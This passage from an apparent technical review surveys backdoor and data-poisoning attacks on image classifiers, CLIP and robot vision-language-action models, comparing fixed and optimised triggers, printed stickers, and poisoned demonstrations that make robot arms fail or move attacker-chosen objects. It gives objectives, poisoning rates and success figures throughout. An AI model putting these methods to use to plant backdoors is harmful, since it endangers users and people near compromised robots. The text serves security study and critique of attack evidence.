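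Relying on a surrogate seems to be less of a weakness here than in lane detection. The attack still worked well when the surrogate and the victim's model were different networks, though the four networks tested were all ResNets or VGGs trained on CIFAR-10. A surrogate trained on only 10 percent of the training set was enough for an attack success rate of 97 percent, but one trained on 5 percent gave only 65 percent. With correct labels, the attacker needed looser limits of 200 pixels, 16 levels and a 5 percent poisoning rate to reach a success rate of 92 percent.

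This trigger isn't suitable for printing. Its pixels can be scattered, and a change of 8 levels at exact positions is unlikely to survive being photographed. Gao and colleagues suggest making the trigger stronger at test time, as Chen and colleagues did with blended triggers in 2017. Gao's group found that this raised the success rate in image files. They say the stronger version could serve as a physical patch, but they didn't make or photograph one. Making the pixels more visible also wouldn't keep scattered dots aligned with the picture when the camera moves.

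### Training the trigger and the model together

An attacker who controls training doesn't need to guess how the victim's model will turn out. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, trained a classifier and a trigger generator together. The generator is a second network, $g_\xi$, that takes a picture and produces faint noise to add to it, so every picture gets a different trigger. The problem is

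$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i}\tfrac12\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)+\tfrac12\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+g_{\xi^*}(x_i)),\,y_t\big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \xi^*=\arg\min_{\xi}\sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+g_\xi(x_i)),\,y_t\big)$$

and no pixel value may change by more than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is also a bilevel problem, but the roles have changed places. In data poisoning, the inner problem is the victim's training, which the attacker can only imitate. In *LIRA*, the inner problem is the search for a trigger that suits the current model, and the attacker runs both.

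Updating the two networks in rapid alternation can make training unstable. Doan and colleagues therefore train the classifier against a fixed generator for a full pass through the data, while updating a copy of the generator. The copy then replaces the generator for the next pass. After 50 passes, they freeze the generator and continue training only the classifier, because on most datasets it needs much longer to reach normal clean accuracy. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) uses a similar alternation to learn small patches.

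The attack success rate was 100 percent on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, German road signs and TinyImageNet, and clean accuracy was about the same as without a backdoor. Forty people who knew how the attack worked tried to separate altered road signs from genuine ones. They were wrong 50.4 percent of the time, compared with 7.4 percent for ordinary patches.

Much of this success depends on the attacker controlling the training. Doan and colleagues compared their attack with WaNet, which warps the picture slightly, and found that WaNet succeeded 99 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 when the attacker ran the training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the attacker could do no more than poison 1 percent of the data, WaNet succeeded 48 percent of the time on ResNet-18 and 8 percent on VGG-16. Other differences between the experiments may have contributed, but the gap is very large.

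*LIRA*'s noise can cover the whole picture, so the method does not help an attacker decide where to put a sticker. The noise is also far too faint to print. Its limit of 0.005 is about 1.3 levels out of 255, which is less than the random noise in many photographs. The generator needs the finished picture as input, so the attacker would have to alter the image file after the photo was taken. Doan and colleagues tested the attack only on image files.

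## Fixed and optimised patterns compared in the same experiments

Success rates from different papers can't be compared to measure how much an attacker gains by optimising a trigger, because the networks, datasets and poisoning rates differ. A few studies tested fixed and optimised patterns side by side. Optimisation made a failed attack work in some tests, but in others a fixed pattern did as well or better.

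### A patch far from the border

A visual prompt adapts a trained model to a new task without changing its weights. The user adds the same learned pixels, such as a patterned border, to every picture before the model classifies it. In *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, the user pays a company to make the border, and a dishonest company hides a backdoor in it. The company minimises the usual two-part loss by adjusting the border's pixels instead of the model's weights.

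The border was 30 pixels wide on 224-by-224-pixel pictures. The trigger was a small black-and-white patch in the bottom-right corner, where it overlapped the border. With 5 percent of the CIFAR-10 training pictures poisoned, this fixed patch had an attack success rate of at least 99.5 percent on all four models, and clean accuracy never fell by much more than one point.

The patch worked less well the closer it was to the middle of the picture. In one test, the success rate was 100 percent when the patch overlapped the border, 84 percent at 26 pixels away, and 18 percent at 54 pixels away. This is probably because the model's weights are frozen, so training can't give the model a new feature that detects the patch. Instead, the border's pixels have to change how the model responds to something far away. One of the four models, CLIP, still responded to a fixed patch in the centre.

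The researchers then tried to make the central patch work on ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. Enlarging the patch to 8 by 8 pixels (on the original 32-pixel picture) and raising the poisoning rate to 15 percent each gave a success rate of only about 33 percent. Giving more weight to the loss on triggered images helped the attack but greatly reduced accuracy on clean images.

Learning the patch's pattern along with the border worked better. The table shows success rates, in percent, for learned patches in the centre. The last column gives the rate for the learned 4 by 4 patch when the border contained no backdoor.

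| Model | 2 by 2, 5% poisoned | 2 by 2, 15% poisoned | 4 by 4, 5% poisoned | 4 by 4, honest border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.3 | 62.3 | 61.6 | 26.6 |
| BiT-M | 87.7 | 99.4 | 96.4 | 27.4 |
| ResNeXt | 61.7 | 94.5 | 93.0 | 17.2 |
| CLIP | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 10.0 |

In the paper's ResNet-50 experiments with 15 percent of the data poisoned, learning the pattern instead of using a fixed patch raised the attack's success rate from about 33 to 62 percent. The attack still failed on more than a third of pictures. The paper also reports that the learned 4 by 4 patch succeeded more than 85 percent of the time on average, but comparing that figure with the 33 percent for fixed patches exaggerates the gain, because the average covers four models and the 33 percent comes from ResNet-50 alone.

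The learned pattern is also partly an adversarial example, so some of its success does not depend on the backdoor. With a benign border, the learned 4 by 4 patch made ResNet-50 give the target label 27 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for a fixed patch in the corner.

The researchers kept the fixed patch for their main experiments because learning a pattern takes extra computation and a fixed one near the border "already works perfectly". An attacker who edits image files can also put a fixed patch in the corner, but one who uses a sticker can't, so the harder, central position is more relevant to a physical attack. However, the study tested its patches only in image files.

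### When the labels have to stay correct

Optimisation can make a much larger difference when the attacker can't change labels. In *NARCISSUS*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) poisoned 25 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 (0.05 percent), with "bird" as the target label. A BadNets patch succeeded 88 percent of the time when added to mislabelled pictures, but 2.6 percent of the time when added to correctly labelled birds. With correct labels, the patch had to be on 70 percent of the bird pictures to succeed more than 90 percent of the time, and by then the model's accuracy on clean birds had dropped from 94 to about 85 percent.

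Their own attack replaces the patch with an optimised pattern. The attacker has some pictures of the target class and a public collection of other pictures, but none of the victim's pictures of other classes. The attack has four steps:

1. Train a surrogate model on the public pictures, then train it for five more passes on the target-class pictures. For the attack on CIFAR-10, the public pictures came from TinyImageNet.
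2. Freeze the surrogate's weights $\theta_s$ and search for a pattern $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{x\in D_t}\ell\big(f_{\theta_s}(x+\delta),\,y_t\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 16,$$

where $D_t$ is the set of target-class pictures and the limit is in levels out of 255.

3. Add $\delta$ to a few target-class pictures and leave their labels alone.
4. At test time, multiply $\delta$ by three and add it to a picture of any other class.

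Step 2 sums over only pictures that already belong to the target class. The search therefore looks for a pattern that makes birds look even more like birds, whereas most surrogate-based searches look for one that makes a cat or a lorry look like a bird. Zeng and colleagues argue that such a pattern depends mainly on the observable features that target-class pictures share, and much less on the boundaries with other classes, which the attacker can't observe. Their transfer tests support this. They paired three surrogate architectures with three victim architectures, and success ranged from 82 to 100 percent across the nine pairs.

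The attack success rates on three datasets, in percent, were as follows.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, 25 poisoned | Faces, 3 poisoned | TinyImageNet, 50 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch, wrong labels | 88.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| BadNets patch, correct labels | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Optimised pattern, correct labels | 97.4 | 99.9 | 85.8 |

The optimised pattern did better with correct labels than the patch did with wrong ones. But the optimised pattern covers the whole picture and the patch only a small part of it, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of optimisation alone.

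*Checkerboard* later tested the same attack on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned pictures and a limit of 10 levels, and it succeeded 0.5 percent of the time, far below the earlier 97 percent. Strengthening the trigger by half at test time raised this only to 1 percent. The fainter trigger can't be the whole explanation, because Zeng and colleagues still measured a success rate of about 31 percent with a limit of 2 levels. The target class was also different (aeroplanes instead of birds), and details of the surrogate's training may have mattered. An attacker who can't test the pattern on the victim's model therefore can't rely on reaching 97 percent.

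### An 8 by 8 square on a phone screen

Zeng and colleagues also made a small version of their trigger for use in front of a camera. It was a square of 8 by 8 pixels for TinyImageNet pictures, which are 64 pixels wide. The search for its pattern $p$ minimises an average over random changes:

$$\min_{p}\;\sum_{x\in D_t}\mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\ell\big(f_{\theta_s}(T(x,p)),\,y_t\big)\Big]$$

Here $T$ puts the square at a random place in the picture, rotates it and shifts its hue. Li and colleagues used the same kind of average to train a model on moved triggers, but here the surrogate is frozen and only the square changes.

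The search moves the square by padding it with zeros to the size of the picture, with margins of random width. A square 8 pixels wide fits into a picture 64 pixels wide in 57 positions in each direction, or 3,249 in all. Each step samples a few of these positions, and the gradients from each sampled position adjust the same 64 pixels in the square. A detail that helps in one place or at one angle but hurts elsewhere tends to cancel out, which leaves mostly features that work almost anywhere.

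Zeng and colleagues placed the optimised square at random positions and rotations on 50 correctly labelled pictures of bullfrogs, then trained a ResNet-18 on the poisoned dataset. They trained two more models in the same way, one with a white square and one with a square of random noise. They then displayed each trigger on an iPhone 13 screen in view of a camera. Only the optimised square caused its model to predict "bullfrog".

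This is weak evidence about real stickers. The result is a video demonstration without a success rate or a number of trials, and the triggers were on a bright screen instead of paper, so the test can't show whether the pattern would survive printing. The camera probably didn't cause the white square's failure. Even in TinyImageNet image files, the BadNets patch had succeeded only 0.2 percent of the time with 50 correctly labelled poisoned pictures. The optimised square probably did better mainly because the model had learned it.

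### A pattern from a formula

An attacker may not need to search for a trigger pattern, even when the poisoned images keep their correct labels. *Checkerboard* derives its pattern from the same idea as the theory of low-variance directions, which favours triggers that stand out from the variation in clean images.

Suppose the attacker adds $\alpha\delta$ to every picture. The average picture shifts by $\alpha\delta$, while the covariance $\Sigma$ stays the same. Measured along a direction $w$, the squared shift divided by the combined variance of clean and triggered pictures is

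$$\frac{\alpha^2\,(w^\top\delta)^2}{2\,w^\top\Sigma\, w},$$

and the direction that separates the two groups best gives

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

The best trigger maximises this quantity. Calculating it requires $\Sigma$, which an attacker without data doesn't know, so the derivation replaces $\Sigma^{-1}$ with an assumption that neighbouring pixels in photographs have similar values. It also requires the trigger to change red, green and blue equally. If $g_i$ is the change at pixel $i$, on a scale from $-1$ to $1$, the score becomes

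$$\lambda\sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2$$

where $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants and each pixel's neighbours are the ones directly above, below, left and right of it. A pair of neighbours contributes most when one is $1$ and the other is $-1$, which makes the squared difference 4. The second sum is largest when every pixel changes by the full amount. A checkerboard with squares one pixel wide achieves both everywhere in the picture, so no pattern can score higher. Only the same checkerboard with light and dark swapped scores equally well.

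The researchers then compared several patterns on CIFAR-10 under the same conditions, with 20 poisoned aeroplane pictures, correct labels and a limit of 10 levels. The middle column is calculated from the geometry of a 32 by 32 picture, which has 1,984 pairs of neighbouring pixels.

| Pattern | Neighbouring pairs that differ | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One-pixel checkerboard | 1,984 | 95.7 |
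| Vertical one-pixel stripes | 992 | 84.0 |
| Horizontal one-pixel stripes | 992 | 58.4 |
| Checkerboard of 2 by 2 blocks | 960 | 33.9 |
| Random light and dark pixels | about 992 | 4.2 |

The pattern with the best score also had the highest success rate, but the other four have almost the same score and success rates ranging from 4 to 84 percent. Regularity seems to matter as well. A convolutional filter can respond to a repeating pattern everywhere in the picture, and random pixels don't repeat. Results for other networks fit this explanation. With 20 poisoned pictures, the checkerboard succeeded 89 to 99 percent of the time on four convolutional networks, but only 36 and 50 percent on two transformers trained from scratch. The researchers suggest instead that transformers need more training data to learn either the task or the backdoor.

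They also measured the covariance from the entire training set and searched numerically for the pattern with the best score. When the search could change each colour separately, the pattern it found succeeded only 10.2 percent of the time, although the extra freedom should allow a higher score. When all three colours had to change equally, the search produced an irregular checkerboard that succeeded 93.5 percent of the time, which was no better than the pattern from a formula that uses no training data.

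The formula also beat more elaborate attacks. With the same limits and the same number of poisoned pictures, the best optimised pattern reached 10 percent success on CIFAR-10. On a 100-class set of ImageNet photographs, the best was COMBAT, which learns its trigger with a generator, at 58 percent against the checkerboard's 84 percent. The poisoning rate in the ImageNet test was only 0.4 percent, but this meant altering 40 percent of the target class. On models without a backdoor, the checkerboard produced the target label in at most 5.2 percent of cases, so nearly all of its success came from the poisoning.

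### Why the checkerboard isn't a sticker

To use *Checkerboard*'s pattern physically, an attacker would have to cover everything in the camera's view and line up each printed square with one pixel of the final picture. Suppose the squares alternate between 10 levels brighter and 10 levels darker than the scene. If the camera moves sideways by half a pixel, each pixel records half of a bright square and half of a dark one, and the two changes cancel.

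Blurring has a similar effect. A strong blur reduced the attack success rate to almost zero on CIFAR-10 and to between 10 and 13 percent on the ImageNet photographs, although a weak blur hardly affected it. The researchers then tried a coarser checkerboard of 2 by 2 blocks with five times as many poisoned pictures on CIFAR-10, and it succeeded 51 to 71 percent of the time under strong blur. Because they made both changes together, the test doesn't show how much the larger blocks helped. Without blur, the same blocks had been a much weaker trigger.

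To make a printable version, an attacker would have to go further in the same direction, with larger squares, much stronger contrast and a pattern confined to a small area. The result would be an ordinary black-and-white patch like those many researchers choose by hand.

### Printed stickers on fruit and packaging

In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested a trigger of this kind on real objects, but optimised its pattern. They attacked CLIP, a model that learns from captioned pictures and classifies a picture by finding the description that fits it best. They poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 picture-caption pairs so that the trigger would make the model answer "banana".

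The trigger looks like a small QR code, measures 16 by 16 pixels (about half a percent of the picture's area), and appears at a random place in each poisoned picture. Liang and colleagues optimised its pattern on a frozen copy of CLIP so that the internal representations of pictures with the trigger would be similar to one another, lie close to those of real banana pictures, and match captions about bananas. In the full attack, the attacker also controls training and adds two penalties that help the backdoor survive later retraining.

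They printed the triggers from six attacks with ordinary printers and stuck them on more than ten kinds of object, including apples, cabbages, dishes and detergent. They photographed the objects with two phone models, varying the angle, distance and lighting, and sometimes bent the stickers or partly covered them. The table shows the attack success rates, in percent, for five of the attacks. It omits the sixth, which barely worked even in image files.

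| Attack | Trigger | Image files | Photographed stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed noise patch | 97.0 | 17.9 |
| TrojVQA | Ready-made icon | 98.3 | 16.0 |
| BadEncoder | Noise patch | 89.0 | 0.0 |
| BadCLIP | Optimised patch | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| BadCLIP++ | Optimised QR-style patch | 99.99 | 65.0 |

The best optimised trigger worked far better on real objects than any fixed one. Liang and colleagues report that the noise patch in particular lost its effect when the camera was at an angle, the sticker changed shape or the object was off centre.

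BadCLIP, an earlier attack by some of the researchers behind BadCLIP++, also uses an optimised patch, but it never worked on real objects. It did worse there than the fixed noise patch, despite succeeding 98.8 percent of the time in image files. Optimising a patch is therefore not enough to make it work physically. BadCLIP++ differs from BadCLIP in several ways, including its black-and-white design, its random position (BadCLIP's patch is always in the centre), its objective and its training penalties. Liang and colleagues credit the QR-style design, because black-and-white blocks keep their structure when a printer or camera blurs them. The earlier experiments on moved triggers suggest that random placement also helped, but no test on real stickers separates the effects of these differences.

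The experiment also can't show that an optimised sticker works better than a piece of white tape, because none of the stickers was a plain square. The BadNets patch here was random noise, and printing and photographing tend to destroy such fine texture. Liang and colleagues don't report how many photographs they took, so the small difference between the noise patch and the icon may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between 65 and 18 percent, unless there were very few photographs.

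In image files, optimised patches also kept working better than a fixed one after part of the model was retrained. Liang and colleagues froze the layers of a poisoned CLIP and trained a new final layer on clean ImageNet pictures, as a user might. The fixed noise patch's success rate fell from 97 to 0.2 percent, while BadCLIP still succeeded 76 percent of the time and BadCLIP++ 87 percent. Both optimised patches make a picture's features in the frozen layers resemble those of a banana, so a new final layer that recognises bananas responds to them too. For the same reason, these patches might fool an unpoisoned CLIP, which the comparison didn't test. Some of their success may therefore come from the patches acting as adversarial patches rather than from a backdoor.

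### The price of an optimised pattern

Computing time is the easiest drawback of optimised patterns to measure. In *Checkerboard*'s timings, attacks that train a surrogate or search for a pattern generally took from roughly 17 minutes to 28 hours to prepare their poisoned pictures. The formula took less than a tenth of a second. A day of computing won't stop a determined attacker, but it is wasted if a fixed patch already succeeds 99 percent of the time.

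Needing knowledge of the model can be a greater obstacle. An attacker who learns a patch together with a visual prompt has to be the one making the prompt. The optimised sticker relied on a copy of CLIP, which is public. Narcissus requires only pictures of the target class and a surrogate model of almost any architecture, but its results varied enormously between two studies of the same dataset.

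Fine detail is the drawback that matters most for a physical trigger. Narcissus's whole-picture pattern has so many abrupt changes between pixels that a frequency-based detector caught every picture containing it. When Zeng and colleagues restricted the search to smooth patterns, the detector caught only 59 percent. The smooth version succeeded 90 percent of the time, but with 0.8 percent of the data poisoned, 16 times the share in the original attack. A camera should also preserve a smooth pattern better, so an attacker who wants that robustness may have to poison more pictures.

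Optimising a pattern is worth these drawbacks mainly when something prevents the attacker from using an easier method. A plain patch can fail when the labels must stay correct, very few pictures can be poisoned, the model is frozen or the trigger is in an awkward position, and an optimised pattern can then make the attack work. An attacker who can mislabel a few percent of the data and choose a good position gains little from optimisation. If the trigger will be shown to a camera, the optimisation also has to include the movement, blur and colour changes it will meet, because a pattern tuned only on clean image files can lose all its effect, as BadCLIP's did.

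## A white patch, a mug and a cup in front of a robot

A vision-language-action model controls a robot using camera pictures and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the bowl on the plate". Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe the three parts that modern versions share. A visual encoder turns each picture into vectors, a language model combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder converts the result into movement. For a typical arm, an action is seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. After one or a few actions, the model receives a new picture and repeats the process.

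A trigger therefore has to work over many steps. In Kalra and colleagues' driving game, pressing the gas at a few bad moments could ruin a run, but an attacker who wants a robot arm to steal a cup needs the backdoor to keep working while the arm approaches the cup, grips it, carries it and lets go. An object left in the scene helps, because it can influence every new decision. An attacker who only wants the robot to fail needs much less control, since small errors add up over a long task.

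Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. Its four main suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) have ten tasks each.

### A robot that loses its way

In *BadVLA*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in versions of OpenVLA, a widely used open model, to make them fail whenever a trigger was in view. They assume an attacker who knows the model's weights and controls its training. The triggers, all tested in simulation, were a block of pixels in the camera image, a red mug and a red stick. The table shows averages over the four suites, in percent.

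| Trigger | Honest model completes task, trigger present | Backdoored model completes task, no trigger | Backdoored model completes task, trigger present | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel block | 97.1 | 95.9 | 0 | 98.3 |
| Red mug | 95.0 | 96.7 | 1.3 | 97.8 |
| Red stick | 95.9 | 95.0 | 1.3 | 96.1 |

The honest model still completed 95 percent of its tasks with the mug there, so the mug wasn't simply in the way.

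The attack success rate here isn't a plain share of failures. If $s$ is the backdoored model's rate of completed tasks and $b$ is the honest model's, the rate is

$$\min\left(1,\;\Big(1-\frac{s_{\text{trigger}}}{b_{\text{trigger}}}\Big)\frac{s_{\text{clean}}}{b_{\text{clean}}}\right).$$

The second factor lowers the score when the backdoor worsens the model's performance without the trigger. On the Long suite, the model with the pixel-block backdoor completed 95.0 percent of tasks without the trigger and none with it, while the honest model completed 96.7 percent. The attack success rate is therefore 95.0 divided by 96.7, or 98.2 percent. The three triggers differ very little. Completion rates in these tests change in steps of about 1.7 points, which is consistent with 60 trials per suite, so the gap between the mug and the stick is only a few trials.

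Zhou, Tie and colleagues also tried patches covering 1, 5 and 10 percent of the picture, in the centre, the top left and the bottom right. Position made almost no difference, and the smallest patch worked only moderately less well. But a square covering 1 percent is a tenth as wide as the picture, which is wider than any square in Abad and colleagues' study. Zhou, Tie and colleagues don't say whether they trained a separate model for each position. If they did, the result shows that a model can learn a patch in any of these places, but not that it would recognise a patch that had moved from its position in training.

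### Two stages and a fixed trigger

*BadVLA* trains the model in two stages. In the first, only the visual part changes. With an untouched copy of the model, $f_{\text{ref}}$, as a reference, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\lVert f_\theta(x_i)-f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\rVert^2\;-\;\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\lVert f_\theta(x'_i)-f_\theta(x_i)\rVert^2.$$

The first term keeps the internal representation of a clean picture $x_i$ unchanged. The second has a minus sign, so it pushes the representation of the same picture with the trigger, $x'_i$, as far away as possible. The cosine similarity between the two representations, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, fell from 0.98 to 0.21.

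In the second stage, the attacker freezes the visual part and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations, so the language model and the action decoder learn to work only with clean representations. When the trigger appears, they receive input unlike anything from their training, as the new layers did in the BadNets experiment with Swedish signs. The arm starts along its usual path and then strays further from it with each step, but the attacker cannot choose what the robot does instead. *TMT* (2026), a study of detecting such backdoors while a robot is running, shows the arm moving away from the objects it should handle.

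Removing the term that separates triggered pictures from clean ones left average attack success at 1 percent. Without the reference term, the model completed only 74 percent of clean tasks, and without the second stage it completed none.

The paper's notation suggests that the attacker also learns the trigger. It introduces the attack with an objective over the weights $\theta$ and the trigger $\delta$ together, which in essence is

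$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\;-\sum_i \log f_\theta(a_i\mid x_i)+\lambda\sum_i \log f_\theta(a_i\mid x_i+\delta),$$

where $a_i$ is the correct action, and it later calls $\delta$ "the learned backdoor pattern". But the algorithm updates only the weights, first those of the visual part and then the others, and no step changes $\delta$. A red mug isn't a small change that training could add to a picture, either. *BadVLA* therefore uses neither joint optimisation nor trigger-model co-training. Its results are evidence about hand-chosen triggers in the hands of an attacker who controls training.

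Further training doesn't easily remove this backdoor. When the researchers took models backdoored on one suite and trained them on another, attack success was between 71 and 100 percent. The lowest figure is due entirely to the second factor in the formula, because that model completed only 70 percent of its new tasks without the trigger.

### Random actions and purposeful ones

*BadVLA* also tested ordinary data poisoning, with a fixed trigger and changed labels as in BadNets, and reports that it failed completely. With each of the three triggers, the poisoned models completed no tasks on any suite, whether or not the trigger was present. Because the training broke the models, this result doesn't show whether poisoning can plant a backdoor.

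The labels may be part of the reason, because each triggered picture came with a random seven-number action, which gave the model nothing consistent to learn. But random labels on triggered pictures shouldn't by themselves ruin a model's behaviour on clean ones, so something else probably went wrong too. The poisoning rate may have been too high, but the paper doesn't report it.

Five months later, *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) described GoBA, an attack in which plain poisoning worked. The attacker contributes demonstrations but cannot access the model or control its training. Human operators steered the simulated arm to pick up a box with a toxic warning label and put it on the right side of the table. They left the instruction unchanged, so a demonstration of moving the box might come with an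 instruction to put soup in a basket. These demonstrations made up 10 percent of the training set.

A model called π0 then moved the box to the attacker's chosen place in 97.0 percent of trials, averaged over the four suites, compared with 58.4 percent for OpenVLA. Neither model's average performance on clean tasks fell. OpenVLA almost always failed its instructed task when the box was there, but in 37 percent of trials it moved toward the box without getting it to the attacker's chosen place.

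Poisoning worked in GoBA but not in *BadVLA*, and the type of trigger can't explain the difference, because poisoning in *BadVLA* also failed with an ordinary mug. Both studies used versions of OpenVLA on the same benchmark, so the choice of model is an unlikely explanation too. The clearest difference is in the actions. Every poisoned demonstration in GoBA leads smoothly to the same goal, which is the nearest thing a robot has to a single target label. The trigger is also the object the robot has to pick up, so the attacker's task closely resembles the picking and placing in the clean demonstrations. This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither study trained the same model on random and purposeful actions at the same poisoning rate.

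In other tests by Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, the attack worked best when the poisoned demonstrations changed both the object and its destination. When they changed only the destination, the robot didn't learn the attacker's goal. The object's shape also mattered because the robot had to hold it. With a knife as the trigger, the robot tried and failed in 59 percent of trials and finished in only 26 percent.

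White, black and noise-patterned packaging all worked, and plain white worked best. Size had little effect, with objects ranging from a tenth to 1.5 times the width of the original. Because the poisoned dataset included variants in different sizes, the test doesn't show that a robot trained on a large box would respond to a tiny one, so the result may not contradict the experiments with small squares on classifiers. Simulated pictures also lack the blur that hides small objects from a real camera.

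### Fried chicken on a real arm

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, tried plain poisoning on a real Franka arm controlled by π0-fast, a faster-training relative of π0. The trigger was a blue cube on the table together with the phrase "\*magic\*" in the instruction. The attacker's task was to throw a piece of fried chicken into a bin in one backdoored model, and to put it on a plate in another. With 4 percent of the demonstrations poisoned, the arm carried out the attacker's task in 50 percent of trials on average.

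Without the trigger, the arm completed only 60 percent of its ordinary tasks. It was unlikely to complete the attacker's task every time either, so a 50 percent success rate on that task may be close to the highest it could reach.

The real-arm test also doesn't show how much of the effect came from the cube. In simulation, *AttackVLA* tested the two parts of the trigger separately and together, using a popcorn container as the object. Averaged over three models, the attacker's task succeeded 46 percent of the time with the object alone, 67 percent with the phrase alone and 58 percent with both. With the object alone, OpenVLA carried out the attacker's task 99 percent of the time on the Object suite but only 5 percent on the Goal suite.

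Results from simulation can overstate how well a visual trigger works in front of a camera. *AttackVLA* repeated an earlier attack that makes the gripper open. The attack succeeded on π0-fast 94 percent of the time with a red dot in simulation, but only 20 percent of the time with a blue cube on a real arm. The triggers differ, so the switch to a real camera may not explain the whole drop.

The study also ran the *BadVLA* attack on three models in simulation, where the pixel patch and the mug made at least 98 percent of tasks fail on average. But Li, Zhao and colleagues warn that such figures are hard to interpret when a model often fails without a trigger. After they planted their own backdoor in SpatialVLA, one of the three, it completed only 14 to 23 percent of Long tasks without a trigger, so a high failure rate with one would be weak evidence that the trigger caused the failures.

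### Two poisoned demonstrations per task

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, used far less poisoned data on a different real arm. Each of four tasks had 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones, about 1 percent. The trigger was an extra blue cup, and the attacker wanted the robot to put it on a white plate and leave the objects named in the instruction alone. Each table entry is a number of trials out of 20.

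| Instructed task | Honest model succeeds, no cup | Backdoored model succeeds, no cup | Backdoored model fails, cup present | Backdoored model completes attacker's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl onto plate | 15 | 14 | 16 | 12 |
| Toy apple into bowl | 14 | 14 | 20 | 8 |
| Yellow cup into tray | 14 | 14 | 18 | 12 |
| Apple into bowl, then to tray | 7 | 6 | 18 | 14 |
| Total out of 80 | 50 | 48 | 72 | 46 |

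The robot failed 72 of its 80 instructed tasks (90 percent) when the cup was there, but also 32 of 80 (40 percent) without it. The backdoor may not account for the whole increase, because the researchers don't report how the honest model behaved on the real arm with an extra cup in the scene.

The 46 completed thefts are stronger evidence, since a clumsy robot is unlikely to place the wrong cup neatly on a plate by accident. With 80 trials, the true rate could plausibly be between about 47 and 68 percent. The attacker did best on the last task, which the robot could rarely do properly. That task had two parts, while moving the blue cup had only one.

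This result isn't a success for plain poisoning, because the attacker has full access to the model and uses a two-stage method. In the first stage, the model stays frozen and the attacker optimises a simulated object's texture, position and size under one objective:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\lambda_v L_v+\lambda_\ell L_\ell+\lambda_a L_a+\lambda_r R.$$

$\phi$ stands for those three properties. $L_v$ is lower when the model attends to the trigger instead of the instructed object, $L_\ell$ is lower when the model gives less weight to that object's name in the instruction, and $L_a$ is lower when the model's actions are closer to the attacker's. $R$ keeps the texture smooth. One objective determines both location and appearance, so this is joint optimisation applied to a solid object.

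In the second stage, the attacker keeps the trigger fixed and trains one set of added weights on clean demonstrations and another on poisoned ones. This separation prevents the clean demonstrations, which make up 99 percent of the data, from outweighing the poisoned ones. The attacker then merges both sets into the model.

In simulation, replacing the original object with an optimised one raised the success rate of the attacker's task from 20.4 to 86.4 percent on the Spatial suite with an improved version of OpenVLA. Both models went through the same second stage and completed 95.2 percent of clean tasks. With the optimised object but ordinary training on the mixed demonstrations, the attacker's success rate was 68.8 percent, so the trigger contributed more than the special training did.

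It isn't clear whether this gain carries over to a real robot arm. Huang and colleagues don't say whether they optimised the blue cup's appearance, and they didn't test a second cup for comparison.

They also repeated GoBA in simulation with 1 percent of the data poisoned. The table gives average percentages over the four suites with the trigger present.

| Model and attack | Instructed task fails | Attacker's task succeeds |
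|---|---|---|
| π0, honest | 8.7 | 0 |
| π0, GoBA | 73.3 | 13.3 |
| π0, Huang and colleagues | 91.1 | 78.3 |
| OpenVLA, honest | 32.3 | 0 |
| OpenVLA, GoBA | 94.2 | 7.7 |
| OpenVLA, Huang and colleagues | 98.8 | 75.3 |

Even at this low rate, plain poisoning with an ordinary object disrupted most tasks, which is further evidence that the total failure in *BadVLA* came from the design of that comparison. Getting the arm to complete the attacker's task was much harder. In the two settings where Huang and colleagues followed the arm stage by stage, it nearly always approached the trigger, so the model had learned to react to the object. On the improved OpenVLA, GoBA mostly failed between lifting the object and letting it go.

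An attacker who can poison 10 percent of the demonstrations may not need an optimised object, because GoBA reached 97.0 percent on π0 with a plain box at that rate. But the two studies used different target tasks and success criteria, so the drop from 97.0 to 13.3 percent doesn't measure the effect of the poisoning rate alone.

### A cup turned upside down

A box with a warning label on a kitchen table may attract notice, and a defence such as *TrustVLA* (2026) can mask a compact trigger while the robot is running. In *FlowHijack*, An, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for triggers that would seem to belong in the scene. Some were familiar objects in a particular state, such as an upside-down cup, an open drawer or a lidded cup.

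An and colleagues attacked π0, which produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it step by step. The attacker controls training and teaches the model to take a wrong direction early in this process when the trigger is present. In one version, the wrong action is the correct one with a small constant offset, which is enough to make the gripper miss. They compared this version with *BadVLA*'s method, which they had adapted to π0. With 10 percent of the demonstrations poisoned, the percentages of triggered tasks that failed were as follows.

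| Method and trigger | Long | Goal | Object | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA*, white pixel block | 95.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| *BadVLA*, object state | 62.2 | 11.2 | 68.9 | 13.4 |
| *FlowHijack*, white pixel block | 86.7 | 93.1 | 95.5 | 91.1 |
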